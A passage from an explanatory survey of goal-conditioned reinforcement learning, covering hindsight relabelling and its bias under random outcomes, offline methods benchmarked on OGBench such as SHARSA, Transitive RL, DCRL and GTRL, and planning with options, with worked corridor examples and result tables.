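Some tasks have no goal state to substitute, such as moving an arm while using little energy. In *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) relabel an attempt with a reward function instead. Their program scores the attempt under a random sample of reward functions and picks the one under which the attempt beats the largest share of recent attempts. It doesn't pick the one with the highest raw score, because a reward function that gives high rewards for everything would always be chosen. They report better final performance than standard relabelling, in some cases with a fifth of the experience.

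### When luck decides the outcome

Suppose the corridor agent can also jump. A jump from cell 0 lands in cell 8 one time in ten and in a pit otherwise. Either way, the agent stays there until the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of jumping for goal 8 is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, far below the 0.430 for walking.

A relabelled copy of a jump has goal 8 only if the jump landed in cell 8. Among those copies, jumping always succeeds and has a value of 0.9. The original copies correct this only partly. Suppose the program commands each of the goals 1 to 8 a hundred times, and the agent jumps every time. The buffer then holds 100 original copies with goal 8, of which about 10 are successes. But about 80 of the 800 jumps landed in cell 8, and with four relabelled copies each, they add 320 successes. Jumping now seems to reach cell 8 in 330 of the 420 copies, or 79%, which gives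 it a value of 0.71. The agent will therefore jump instead of walking, and miss cell 8 nine times out of ten.

Schroecker and Isbell trace the error to choosing the substitute goal after seeing where the transition led, which is equivalent to training in a different environment where actions are more likely to lead to the goal. In their example, an agent walks beside a cliff and random disturbances can push it over. HER learns about the far end of the path only from walks that reached it, so it underestimates the danger and the agent takes a route too close to the edge. In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias. Their grid has a short route through squares that stop the robot 75% of the time. With HER, the robot took the short route and succeeded less often than with ordinary Q-learning.

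Blier and Ollivier proved that if an environment has an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there, HER overestimates the value of that action in every unfrozen state and for every goal. In their experiments, the agent learned to choose this action every time. They also proved that HER has no such bias if the environment is deterministic and every goal is reachable from every state. The 2017 experiments used a deterministic simulated arm, so they could not have revealed the problem.

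One correction weights each copy by its outcome's true share divided by that outcome's share in the data. Suppose half of the jumps labelled with goal 8 got that label regardless of the outcome, and the other half got it through relabelling. If 10% of the first half and all of the second half succeed, the success rate in the data is 55%, while the true rate is 10%. Successes get a weight of 0.10/0.55 ≈ 0.18 and failures get 0.90/0.45 = 2, which brings the estimated success rate back to 10%.

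The agent does not have the true shares, so Schramm and colleagues train a network to estimate how likely each goal is to come up later in the episode, and calculate the weights from those estimates. They also give the value function two goals, one that guides the policy and one that determines the reward, and relabel only the second. They report that this counteracts the bias without making learning slower or less stable. But extreme weights make the updates noisy, and performance was best when they kept the weights between about 0.77 and 1.3. In the jump example, that limit would leave the estimated success rate at 42%.

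Another correction, by Blier and Ollivier, avoids choosing goals by outcome. Each transition directly raises the value of the goal that its state achieves, while the bootstrapped part of the update uses a goal drawn independently of what happened. The method is unbiased even when outcomes are random, but its updates vary more than HER's and it learns less efficiently in deterministic environments. Schroecker and Isbell instead train a model of which goals the agent achieves after each action, and combine its predictions with ordinary updates on the commanded goals. When they added noise to the sliding task, with more noise for more forceful movements, HER learned quickly at first but ended with a noticeably worse policy than their method.

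Schramm and colleagues argue that the proof behind Bias-Corrected HER, an earlier method for correcting bias in hindsight experience replay (HER), is invalid because it assumes that the next state is independent of the substitute goal.

### Imitating whatever reached the goal

Relabelled attempts can also train a policy without any values. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes a recorded attempt and picks a step i and a later step j. It then trains the policy to choose the recorded action aᵢ when it is in state sᵢ and the goal is sⱼ. In symbols, it maximises the average of

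log π(aᵢ | sᵢ, sⱼ)

over all such pairs. The agent collects new attempts with the improved policy, adds them to the buffer, and repeats. Jurgenson and Tamar (2023), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction*, describe this as easier to train than methods based on values, which are sensitive to their settings. The program doesn't need a reward function.

The formula doesn't include how long the agent took, so the policy copies detours. Suppose the corridor agent walks from cell 3 to cell 2, back to cell 3, and on to cell 4. For goal 4, the record contains two actions from cell 3, one left and one right, so GCSL learns to choose each half the time. Q-learning on the same three moves gives a value of 0.9 for moving right and 0.729 for moving left, so the agent moves right.

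GCSL also imitates actions that reached a goal by luck. If the buffer contains 100 jumps and ten complete walks from cell 0, about ten of the jumps and all ten walks end in cell 8. If each arrival is counted once, the policy learns to jump about half the time when the goal is cell 8, because the roughly 90 failed jumps never appear with that goal.

GCSL also tends to train less on distant goals. Jurgenson and Tamar prove that it never trains more often on a goal K + 1 steps away than on one K steps away. For example, if GCSL randomly picks one of the eight moves in a complete walk from cell 0 to cell 8, then randomly picks one of the later cells as the goal, the goal is one step away in 34% of the samples and eight steps away in 1.6%.

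Their remedy trains a second model, on the same data, to predict a state about halfway to the goal, and the policy heads for that state instead of the goal. After training both methods on examples of shortest paths, they measured how often each predicted the first move of the shortest path. Adding the halfway state raised accuracy from 74% to 77% in a grid of 25 large rooms, but lowered it from 85% to 63% in a maze of two intertwined spiral corridors. A slightly wrong halfway state usually lies in the same room as the correct one, but in the spirals it may lie in the other corridor and require a completely different route.

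### Choosing which goals to practise

Relabelling only reuses experience the agent already has. Where it goes next depends largely on the goal it is commanded to reach. A beginner that always aims for cell 8 will rarely reach it, and an expert will learn nothing by always aiming for cell 1.

Many methods therefore look for goals of intermediate difficulty, and Colas and colleagues describe several in their survey. Goal GAN records how often the agent reaches each goal and trains a network to generate goals with a success rate in the middle range. Other systems train a second policy to propose goals and reward it for those that are neither too easy nor impossible. Others train several value functions and have the agent practise the goals on which they disagree, since the functions tend to agree when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Racanière and colleagues drew goals evenly from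 all levels of difficulty, which seemed more stable than Goal GAN and worked better on complex tasks.

Luck can also mislead these methods. If a locked door blocks a goal in half of all episodes, the agent's success rate will stay at 50% however much it practises, and the goal will always seem moderately difficult. Agents can avoid this by measuring progress, which is the change in success rate. A goal whose success rate has risen from 20% to 50% has a progress of 0.3, while the blocked goal has a progress of 0. Some agents use the absolute value of this change, so that they return to goals they have begun to forget.

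A goal can have the right difficulty and still lead away from the task that matters. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, choose practice goals from states that the agent has already achieved, looking for ones that are both easy to reach and close to the real goals. For each real goal g, the program looks for a past state s with a low score of

distance between g and m(s) − (1/L) × V(s₀, m(s))

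where s₀ is the starting state and L sets how much closeness counts against ease. Suppose the corridor agent wants to reach cell 8, and has values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 for reaching cells 3, 4 and 5. With 1/L = 5, their scores are 1.5, 1.0 and 2.5, so the agent practises cell 4. To keep the goals varied, the program takes at most one state from each past attempt. Ren and colleagues report that agents needed substantially less experience than with HER on a range of robot tasks.

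The score uses straight-line distance, and the theory behind it assumes that nearby goals have similar values. If there were a wall between cells 5 and 6, the method would send an agent trying to reach cell 8 towards cell 5, which would be a dead end.

In all of these methods, a person still decides what counts as a goal. Colas and colleagues call agents "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", if they generate their own goals and calculate their own rewards for reaching them. Most such agents choose from goals similar to what they have already encountered, which limits what they can discover. IMAGINE is an exception because it describes goals in sentences and recombines their parts. An agent that has learned about pushing a cube and grasping a ball could set itself the goal of pushing the ball before it has ever seen that happen.

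### Relabelling with every goal

HER requires a choice of substitute goals. LEO (Matthews et al., 2026) removes that choice by using each transition to update the value for every goal on its list. This also removes the bias in the jump example, because every jump updates the value for goal 8, including the jumps that end in the pit, so the estimate settles at 0.09.

In the same experiments, adding HER to a basic learner made it perform better than LEO alone in the simpler version of Craftax, but helped only slightly in the full game. The small gain may be because a Craftax state satisfies many goals at once, so a randomly chosen substitute goal will usually be easy. When the task was to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, LEO did best in a small maze but was about level with HER in a larger one.

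During practice, Matthews and colleagues also gave the agent only goals that it had already met at least once, even by accident. This rule helped the other methods enough to narrow LEO's lead in the full game. When the agent reached a goal, the program immediately gave it a new one instead of restarting the game, so some attempts began in places the agent could not have reached in a single attempt.

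## Learning to reach distant goals from recorded data

The methods so far let the agent decide what to try next. Often, however, the only data available is a fixed set of recordings made earlier without rewards. Offline goal-conditioned learning uses such recordings to train a policy that can reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. Relabelling still supplies the goals, but the agent cannot test its estimates by acting. If a network overestimates the value of an action that no recording contains, the error remains, whereas an agent that keeps practising would try the action, fail and correct the value.

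### Tasks, recordings and scores

Most of this work uses *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with eight types of environment and 85 sets of recordings. In the mazes, the agent controls a point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid with 21 joints. In other tasks, it dribbles a ball, stacks cubes with a robot arm, opens drawers, draws pictures, or solves "Lights Out", a puzzle in which pressing a button flips the colour of that button and its neighbours. The longest humanoid task takes about 3,000 steps, and the largest puzzle has 24 buttons and about 16.8 million possible colour patterns.

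Each task has five start-goal pairs. The agent attempts each pair several times, and its score is the average success rate. In some versions, the goal contains only what the test checks, such as the robot's position. The later studies in this section mostly use these versions.

The recordings differ in quality. In one set of maze recordings, a slightly noisy expert walks between random goals. Another set contains only routes of at most four cells, although the test may require joining eight of them. In a third, the robot changes direction at random every ten steps. For the robot arm, a script moves random cubes or presses random buttons.

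The short pieces test whether a method can join parts of different recordings, which is called stitching. Suppose one recording in the corridor goes from cell 0 to cell 4 and another goes from cell 4 to cell 8. Both take the shortest route, but neither shows the trip from 0 to 8, so an agent that only imitates has no example to copy. Q-learning can join them. The program relabels the move from cell 3 to cell 4 with goal 8, so the move's target becomes 0.9 × V(4,8), and it learns V(4,8) from the second recording. This works only if the program draws some goals from other recordings.

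### The best recorded action

Offline, the maximum over actions in the Q-learning update tends to pick one whose value is too high because no recording corrects it. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a common base method, considers only recorded actions and fits the value with a lopsided loss. For an estimate x and a target y, the loss is

|κ − 1(x > y)| × (x − y)²

where 1(x > y) equals 1 if the estimate is above the target and 0 otherwise. With κ = 0.5 the estimate settles at the average of the targets. As κ approaches 1, it moves towards the largest.

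On the earlier walk with a detour (cells 3, 2, 3, 4), the two actions from cell 3 have values of 0.9 and 0.729 for goal 4. Their average is 0.815. The estimate rises to 0.849 with κ = 0.7 and to 0.883 with κ = 0.9, close to the correct 0.9. The program then trains a policy to choose actions with high values, with a penalty for actions that differ greatly from the recorded ones.

The lopsided loss has a weakness that matters later. It favours high targets whether they come from a good action or from luck.

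### How errors grow with distance

Bootstrapping passes each estimate's error on to the next, so errors build up with distance from the goal. If each update in the corridor inflates the value by 1%, the value of a cell eight moves from the goal is about 8% too high, and the value of a cell 200 moves away is more than seven times its correct value.

The differences in value that guide the agent also shrink as the goal gets farther away. With a discount of 0.99 and a goal 200 moves away, stepping towards the goal instead of away from it changes the value by only 0.003. Two moves from the goal, the same choice changes the value by 0.02. A network with errors of about 0.01 could guide the agent in the second case but not in the first. Zhang (2026) makes this argument for a simplified task in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*. The proposed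 method uses a second value function to pick out recorded states that seem to bring the agent closer to its goal, then adds extra reward to moves associated with those states. Zhang reports better average results than goal-conditioned IQL, but the method depends on the second value function estimating progress correctly.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would help on four of OGBench's hardest tasks: a humanoid in a giant maze, puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and an arm that arranges eight cubes. They generated up to one billion transitions for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. To remove other sources of difficulty, they gave the agents exact positions instead of images and dropped test goals that the recordings might not prepare an agent for. The same algorithms could solve versions with fewer objects from the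 same kind of recordings, so the style of the data was adequate.

The team trained four standard methods: imitation, IQL, a contrastive method described below, and SAC+BC, which combines Q-learning with a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the eight-cube task. Scores often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. The researchers then enlarged SAC+BC's network by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or fell, and the eight-cube task remained unsolved. Changing the learning rate, batch size, network design and other settings did not fix the problem.

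To find the cause, Park and colleagues used a "combination lock". It works like the corridor where every wrong move leads back to cell 0, except that the correct action varies from state to state. The recordings covered the states evenly, so exploration did not affect the results. On locks of 256 to 4,096 states, the team compared ordinary one-step Q-learning with a version whose targets span 64 steps. The correct values are the same for both.

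One-step learning began to fail on shorter locks than 64-step learning did. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step values were much further from the truth, and their errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. A network can therefore fit its targets closely and still be badly wrong if the targets are wrong. Larger networks and slower learning gave limited or no improvement. The researchers concede that some untried combination of settings might make one-step learning work, but the 64-step version already worked with the standard network.

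### Longer updates and SHARSA

An n-step return carries value over n recorded moves at once. With the corridor's convention that V(g,g) = 1, the update is

V(s_t,g) ← γⁿ V(s_{t+n},g)

If the agent reaches the goal in the recording after k moves, with k no larger than n, the target is γᵏ. For n = 4, the value of cell 0 for goal 8 becomes 0.6561 × V(4,8), so value from the goal reaches cell 0 in two updates instead of eight. However, the target depends on the moves the agent made during those n steps, even if they were poor. On the walk with the detour, a three-step update from cell 3 for goal 4 gives 0.9³ = 0.729, although the goal is one move away.

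Changing SAC+BC from one-step to n-step targets, with the same network, greatly improved its results on many of the large tasks. It did not solve the arrangement of eight cubes. A policy that takes a distant goal as input has to produce the right next movement from it, and that movement can depend on everything that lies between. Park and colleagues therefore also shortened the distance that the policy has to deal with. Their method, SHARSA, chooses an action as follows:

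1. A high-level policy, trained by imitation, proposes N states that the agent could plausibly reach n steps from now.
2. A value function Qʰ scores each proposal w for the commanded goal, and the agent takes the one with the highest Qʰ(s,w,g) as its subgoal.
3. A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, chooses the next primitive action for reaching that subgoal.

The value function learns from recorded stretches of n steps:

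Qʰ(s_t, s_{t+n}, g) ← r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n−1} + γⁿVʰ(s_{t+n},g)

Here Vʰ is the average of Qʰ over the stretches that start in a given state, so the values describe how well the recorded behaviour does. The improvement comes from picking the best of the N proposals. A variant called double SHARSA also picks the best of several low-level actions.

SHARSA and its variant were the only methods with more than trivial success on all four tasks. No method mastered all four, and some scores fell as the data grew. An n-step update also shortens the chain of estimates only by a factor of n, so the problem returns on longer tasks. The remaining remedies use a structure that values have when the task is to reach a goal, but lack under ordinary rewards.

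### Learning which states follow which

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes bootstrapping altogether. A network f(s,a,g) looks at a recorded state and action together with another state g, and learns to tell whether g came later in the same recording or is a random state from the whole collection. Writing g⁺ for a later state and g⁻ for a random one, training maximises the average of

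log σ(f(s,a,g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s,a,g⁻)))

where σ turns the network's output into a probability. The best possible f is the logarithm of a ratio: how common g is among the states that follow (s,a), divided by how common it is overall. If cell 6 makes up 10% of all recorded cells but 30% of those that follow a move right from cell 4, the ratio is 3. If it makes up 5% of those that follow a move left, the ratio is 0.5, and an agent with goal 6 moves right.

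No target contains another estimate, so errors don't build up along a chain. However, the network learns what followed in the recordings, not what could follow. In Park and colleagues' benchmark, the contrastive method steered the four-legged robot through the large maze in 83% of attempts after learning from long recordings, but in 11% after learning from short pieces. The success rate of HIQL, which trains one policy to set subgoals for another, fell only from 91% to 67%. The contrastive method does handle chance events comparatively well, because it counts unlucky outcomes along with lucky ones.

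### Networks that obey the triangle inequality

If the outcome of every action is certain, the optimal value is γ^d(s,g), where d(s,g) is the fewest moves needed to get from s to g. These distances obey the triangle inequality, which means a route through an intermediate state w cannot be shorter than the best route.

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

Such a distance need not be the same in both directions, since pushing a cube off a table is quicker than getting it back. Mathematicians call a distance of this kind a quasimetric. A designer can build the inequality into the network, so that it holds whatever the network has learned. One simple formula that does so is

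d(s,g) = max over i of max(0, φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(g))

where the φᵢ are outputs of the network. In the corridor, two outputs are enough. If φ₁ is the cell number and φ₂ is minus the cell number, the formula gives |s − g|.

Quasimetric RL (QRL), from Wang and colleagues in 2023, trains such a network by pushing random pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded move at 1 or less. In the corridor, eight recorded moves lead from cell 0 to cell 8, so the inequality limits the distance from cell 0 to cell 8 to at most 8, and training pushes it up to that limit. The moves can come from different recordings, so the method can stitch. For a point in OGBench's large maze, QRL succeeded in 86% of attempts with long recordings and 84% with short pieces. It did poorly with more complicated bodies and objects, succeeding in 5% of attempts with the humanoid in the large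 maze and 5% when moving a single cube.

### Multiplying the values of two shorter trips

In terms of values, the triangle inequality becomes a product rule:

V(s,g) ≥ V(s,w) × V(w,g)

The two sides are equal if w lies on a shortest route. For the trip from cell 0 to cell 8 through cell 4, the product is 0.6561 × 0.6561 = 0.430, the correct value. For the trip from cell 0 to cell 4 through cell 6, the product is 0.531 × 0.81 = 0.430, well below the correct value of 0.656.

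A program can use the rule as an update. It starts with V(s,s) = 1 and a value of γ for every pair of states one move apart, and then repeatedly sets

V(s,g) ← max over w of V(s,w) × V(w,g)

The first round gives correct values for cells two moves apart, the second for cells up to four apart, and the third for cells up to eight apart. The corridor needs three rounds instead of eight sweeps, and a goal 200 moves away would need eight rounds instead of 200 sweeps.

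The idea goes back to Kaelbling's 1993 paper, but for three decades it worked mainly in small mazes and grids. When a neural network estimates the values, taking the maximum over all midpoints selects the one whose value is most overestimated. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) instead considers only midpoints that lie between s and g in the same recording, and replaces the maximum with the lopsided loss, usually with κ = 0.7. It also gives short trips more weight in training, because the values of long trips depend on them.

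Trained on up to a billion transitions, Transitive RL succeeded in 79% of attempts in the humanoid's giant maze, 97% in the 20-button puzzle and 51% in the 24-button puzzle. One-step learning succeeded in 3%, 19% and 13%. Two earlier methods that used the product rule scored 2% or less on all three. Park and colleagues also tried n-step learning with several values of n. With the best value for each task, it did about as well as Transitive RL, which doesn't require tuning n. Choosing midpoints at random from all the recordings made Transitive RL substantially worse.

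However, because of the restriction to one recording, the method never directly trains the value for a pair of cells that don't appear in the same recording. If the corridor data consist of a walk from 0 to 4 and another from 4 to 8, it never trains V(0,8) directly, even though it learns V(0,4) and V(4,8), whose product would give V(0,8).

### DCRL

Transitive RL picks trips and midpoints at random, so it often updates the value of a long trip before the values of its two halves are any good. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, put the updates in order. Their method, DCRL (Divide-and-Conquer RL), works as follows:

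1. The program picks a random stretch of a recording and splits it at its midpoint. It splits each half again and continues until only single moves remain.
2. It queues all the pieces, shortest first. A single move has the value γ.
3. For each longer piece, it trains the value towards the product of the values of its two halves. The midpoint is fixed, so there is no maximum that could favour overrated midpoints.
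4. It works through 128 such queues in parallel and draws each training batch from all of them, so that a batch contains stretches from many recordings.
5. In the same training step, it applies an n-step update with goals from anywhere in the data, using the lopsided loss.

For a recorded walk from cell 0 to cell 8, the queue holds eight single moves, four pairs of moves worth 0.81 each, two four-move stretches worth 0.6561 each, and the whole walk, worth 0.430. These products give the value of the route the agent took, including any detours. The n-step update has to find shorter routes and join different recordings.

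Jeon and Lee compare methods by bootstrap depth, the number of estimates that have to become correct one after another before a long trip's value can. Stretches of up to n moves count as known. For a trip of H moves, the depths are

n-step learning: ⌈H/n⌉ − 1
DCRL: ⌈log₂(H/n)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With H = 2,048 and n = 64, n-step learning has a depth of 31 and DCRL a depth of 5. Transitive RL with the same n-step update also has a logarithmic depth on average, but if every random midpoint fell next to an end of its stretch, the depth would be 1,984.

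DCRL's tree shortens the time before correct values can reach the longest trips, but a smaller depth doesn't guarantee a smaller error. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the error bound is 31ε for both methods, because n-step learning makes 31 updates in a row and DCRL's five-level tree contains 31 products.

Results on the combination lock show that this matters in practice, at least when the products are used in the right order. Jeon and Lee measured the average error in the estimated distance for trips at least half as long as the lock. With 2,048 states, n-step learning and a version of DCRL that used the same products in random order were both off by 9.1 steps. When DCRL used the shortest pieces first, its error stayed roughly flat as the lock grew. With 1,024 states, the order made little difference, with an error of 1.8 steps for shortest-first and 1.6 for random order.

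The main comparison covers the four tasks from the horizon study and an arrangement of four cubes. The four-cube data contain 100 million transitions, and the others a billion. The scores are success rates in per cent:

| Task | One-step | n-step | Contrastive | QRL | Transitive RL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 78 | 62 | 3 | 79 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19 | 92 | 1 | 0 | 97 | 90 | 100 |
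| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 13 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 49 | 17 | 1 | 45 | 55 | 64 |

DCRL has the highest average, but this depends on the mix of tasks. It leads in the maze and on the puzzles, while SHARSA, which has a separate policy for subgoals, does twice as well with four cubes and three times as well with eight. The cube tasks take fewer steps than the giant maze, so distance alone cannot explain their difficulty. In CALVIN, another set of robot-arm tasks, the agent has to complete four jobs in a row. DCRL finishes all four in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best hierarchical method and none for the other flat methods.

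The full DCRL method averaged 68% on ten standard OGBench tasks. It averaged 39% without the ordered splitting, 45% without the n-step update, and 62% when it chose the midpoint with the highest product instead of the middle one. In the giant maze, the order of training mattered far more than the evenness of the splits. Training the longest pieces first cut success from 93% to 18%, while splitting at random points instead of midpoints lowered it only to 92%.

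Two details weaken the comparison with Transitive RL. In the tests of individual parts, Transitive RL reached 52% to 54% in the giant maze, against 79% in the main table, so the size of DCRL's lead depends on which figure one uses. DCRL also needs a suitable n for each task. With n at 1 or 5, it did about as well as n-step learning and worse than Transitive RL with the same n-step update added. It outperformed both from n = 25.

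### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

QRL, Transitive RL and DCRL all assume deterministic dynamics, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. OGBench includes a maze where this assumption fails because it contains teleporters. Each teleporter sends the robot to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. QRL's success rate with the point robot was 86% in the ordinary large maze and 4% in the teleporter maze.

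Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, work through a small case. An action leads from s to state A or state B with equal chance. The goal is one move from A and ten moves from B. With a discount of 0.99, the true value of s is

½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ = 0.938

A recording that happened to pass through A shows one move from s to A and one from A to the goal. Transitive RL and DCRL give each recorded move the value 0.99, so the product of the two values is 0.980. That is the value the agent would have if it could choose to land in A.

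Even with correct values for the two parts, the product would not equal the true value. The agent reaches A only half the time, so the true V(s,A) is 0.495, and multiplying by 0.99 gives 0.490. The product leaves out trips through B, which contribute the remaining 0.448. Jeon and Lee make the general point that the average of a product need not equal the product of the averages. DCRL's exact split of a trip into two factors therefore fails.

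The inequality still holds, since 0.490 is less than 0.938. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the overestimate comes from the single moves, where the program treats a lucky outcome as something the agent can choose. They prove that repeating the product update then leads to the value of the luckiest possible route, and that more data does not help. In the corridor with the risky jump, one recorded success would raise the estimated value of jumping to ten times its true value.

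Their method, GTRL, adds one-step bootstrapping to Transitive RL. Half of the training goals come from anywhere in the data, and for these the target is γQ(s′,a′,g), where s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. GTRL picks these goals without regard to how the move turned out, so the estimate averages over good and bad luck. Using these goals also provides targets for pairs of states that no recording connects. For goals later in the same recording, GTRL takes the larger of the one-step target and Transitive RL's product. It weights these examples by Q(s,a,g) divided by γQ(s′,a′,g), so moves that turned out unusually well count for less. Schramm and colleagues used similar weights but needed a separate network for them.

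GTRL had an average success rate of 42% on four teleporter tasks, compared with 33% for Transitive RL and 38% for the next-best method, a relative of IQL. On five tasks with short recordings, GTRL averaged 35%, Transitive RL 10% and QRL 25%, although QRL did much better than GTRL with the point in the large maze. On ten ordinary tasks, GTRL averaged 73% and Transitive RL 55%. Most of this improvement seems to come from the additional goals, since removing them lowered success by up to 61 percentage points on ordinary tasks and up to 20 on teleporter tasks.

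The value estimates are probably still somewhat optimistic, because taking the larger of two targets and using a lopsided loss both favour lucky outcomes. The weights also come from the value network whose errors they are meant to correct. Pairs of states that no recording connects still depend on one-step updates, whose errors build up over long distances. Chowdhury and colleagues did not compare GTRL with DCRL, and their 19 tasks include none of the five long ones in the table above.

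## Defining multi-step actions and planning with them

An n-step update carries value across several moves at once, but it depends on which moves were recorded. A designer can instead define a multi-step behaviour as a single choice, called an option. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) looked for the smallest extension of reinforcement learning that would allow such choices.

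### The three parts of an option

An option consists of:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option
- an internal policy π, which chooses the primitive actions while the option runs
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state the agent reaches.

For example, an agent may start an option for opening a door only when there is a door in front of it. The option's internal policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. Klissarov and colleagues point out that if the door is stuck, an agent that has only this option may never get through, although an unusual push might have worked.

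The initiation set also reduces the designer's work. An option for docking a robot with its charger, for example, needs a policy only for states where the charger is in sight, and the designer can make the option end if the robot loses sight of it. In a Markov option, actions and termination depend only on the current state. The state does not record when the option started, so ending it after 20 steps requires a semi-Markov option, whose actions and termination can depend on everything that has happened since it started.

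The corridor needs two options:

| Option | Initiation set | Internal policy | Ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Run to 4" | Cells 0 to 3 | Move right | Cell 4 |
| "Run to 8" | Cells 4 to 7 | Move right | Cell 8 |

A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option that always ends after one step. A high-level policy can therefore choose among short and long options without treating them differently.

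### Choices that take varying amounts of time

"Run to 4" takes four steps from cell 0 and one step from cell 3. A Markov decision process can't represent this difference because every choice in it lasts one step. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) represents it by specifying, for each state and choice, the expected discounted reward along the way and the probability of each combination of end state and duration.

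Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process with a fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), provided the agent runs every option to its end. The environment's response depends only on the current state and action, and the option's choices depend only on what has happened since it started, so the starting state and the option determine the probabilities of everything that happens until the option ends. In the middle of an option, the state alone does not predict the next action. For example, a robot arm holding a cup above a table may be picking it up or putting it down, depending on which option is running.

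To plan with options, a program needs to predict their consequences. Suppose that option o starts in state s and ends in state s′ after k steps. The return is the discounted reward collected along the way, plus γᵏ times the return from s′. The average of the first part is the option's reward model:

r(s,o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r_k]

The second part is the average of γᵏV(s′), where both k and s′ may vary. Let P(s′,k) be the probability that the option ends in s′ after exactly k steps. Grouping the terms by end state gives the discounted transition model:

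p(s,o,s′) = Σ over k of γᵏ P(s′,k)

This number combines how likely an outcome is with how long it takes. If an option always ends in the same state, taking four steps half the time and six steps the other half, its entry for that state is (0.6561 + 0.5314)/2 = 0.594. An option that always took the average of five steps would have a slightly lower entry, 0.590, so the average duration is not enough to calculate the entry.

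Adding the two parts and choosing the best option gives the Bellman equation over options:

V(s) = max over o of [r(s,o) + Σ over s′ of p(s,o,s′)V(s′)]

The maximum covers only the options that can start in s. If all of them are primitive actions, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

In the corridor, both options have a reward model of 0, because the only payment is the fixed value of 1 at the goal. "Run to 4" from cell 0 has a single non-zero transition entry, 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 for cell 4. With the goal at cell 8, the sweeps go as follows:

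| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After 1 sweep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |
| After 2 sweeps | 0.430 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |

As with four-step updates, cell 0 has its correct value after two sweeps instead of eight. The shorter chain would also help if the program had to learn its models from experience. Klissarov and colleagues note that models of long behaviours cover the same distance in fewer applications, so model errors have fewer chances to build up.

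If the models are correct, the agent will on average achieve the value that the plan predicts, although the plan is only the best one for the available options. According to Sutton and colleagues, planning methods that simplify a problem by merging states generally can't guarantee that the agent will achieve the predicted value on average.

### Four rooms

Their main test used a grid of four rooms joined by single-cell hallways. A move went in the chosen direction two times in three, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. Each room had two exits and an option for reaching each one by a shortest path. The researchers wrote all eight options by hand and gave the planning program exact models of them.

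When the goal was in a hallway and the program had only primitive actions, correct values spread by one cell per sweep, so most cells still had a value of 0 after two sweeps. With the hallway options, the first sweep gave accurate values to every cell in the rooms next to the goal. The second sweep did the same for the other rooms, and by then the program had an optimal policy. Each sweep also took less computation, because a cell had two options with two likely end states each, instead of four actions with four possible outcomes each.

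Sutton and colleagues call this a particularly favourable case because the options ended where the goal was. They then moved the goal to the middle of a room, where no hallway option ends, and let the program use options and primitive actions together. For the first two sweeps, the primitive actions spread value outwards from the goal one cell at a time. Once value reached a hallway, the options spread it from room to room, and the values were close to correct everywhere after four sweeps.

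Each option adds work to every sweep in which the program considers it, so adding options does not always make planning faster. Hauskrecht and colleagues showed in 1998 that extra options can slow planning down if the starting values are too high.

An agent without models can learn the values of options by trial and error. After each completed option, it updates

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[r + γᵏ max over o′ of Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o)]

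where r is the discounted reward collected during the k steps. In the four rooms, agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner than an agent with primitive actions alone, even in the first episode. When the goal was in the middle of a room, however, the agent with only hallway options ended up worse than the others, because it could reach the goal only by stumbling on it between two hallways.

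### Learning from fragments

This update treats an option as a single indivisible step. A run from cell 0 to cell 4 produces one training example, for cell 0, although the agent also passed through cells 1, 2 and 3 and did what "run to 4" requires there. An option that the agent never completes produces no examples.

Intra-option learning uses the steps inside. After every primitive action, the program updates each option whose internal policy would have chosen that action, whether or not the option was running:

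Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[r + γU(s′,o) − Q(s,o)]

U(s′,o) = (1 − β(s′))Q(s′,o) + β(s′) max over o′ of Q(s′,o′)

U is the value of arriving in s′ with option o running. The option either continues, or it ends and the agent picks the best option available. If "run to 8" could also start in cells 0 to 3, a single move from cell 2 to cell 3 would update both corridor options, even if the agent was moving at random.

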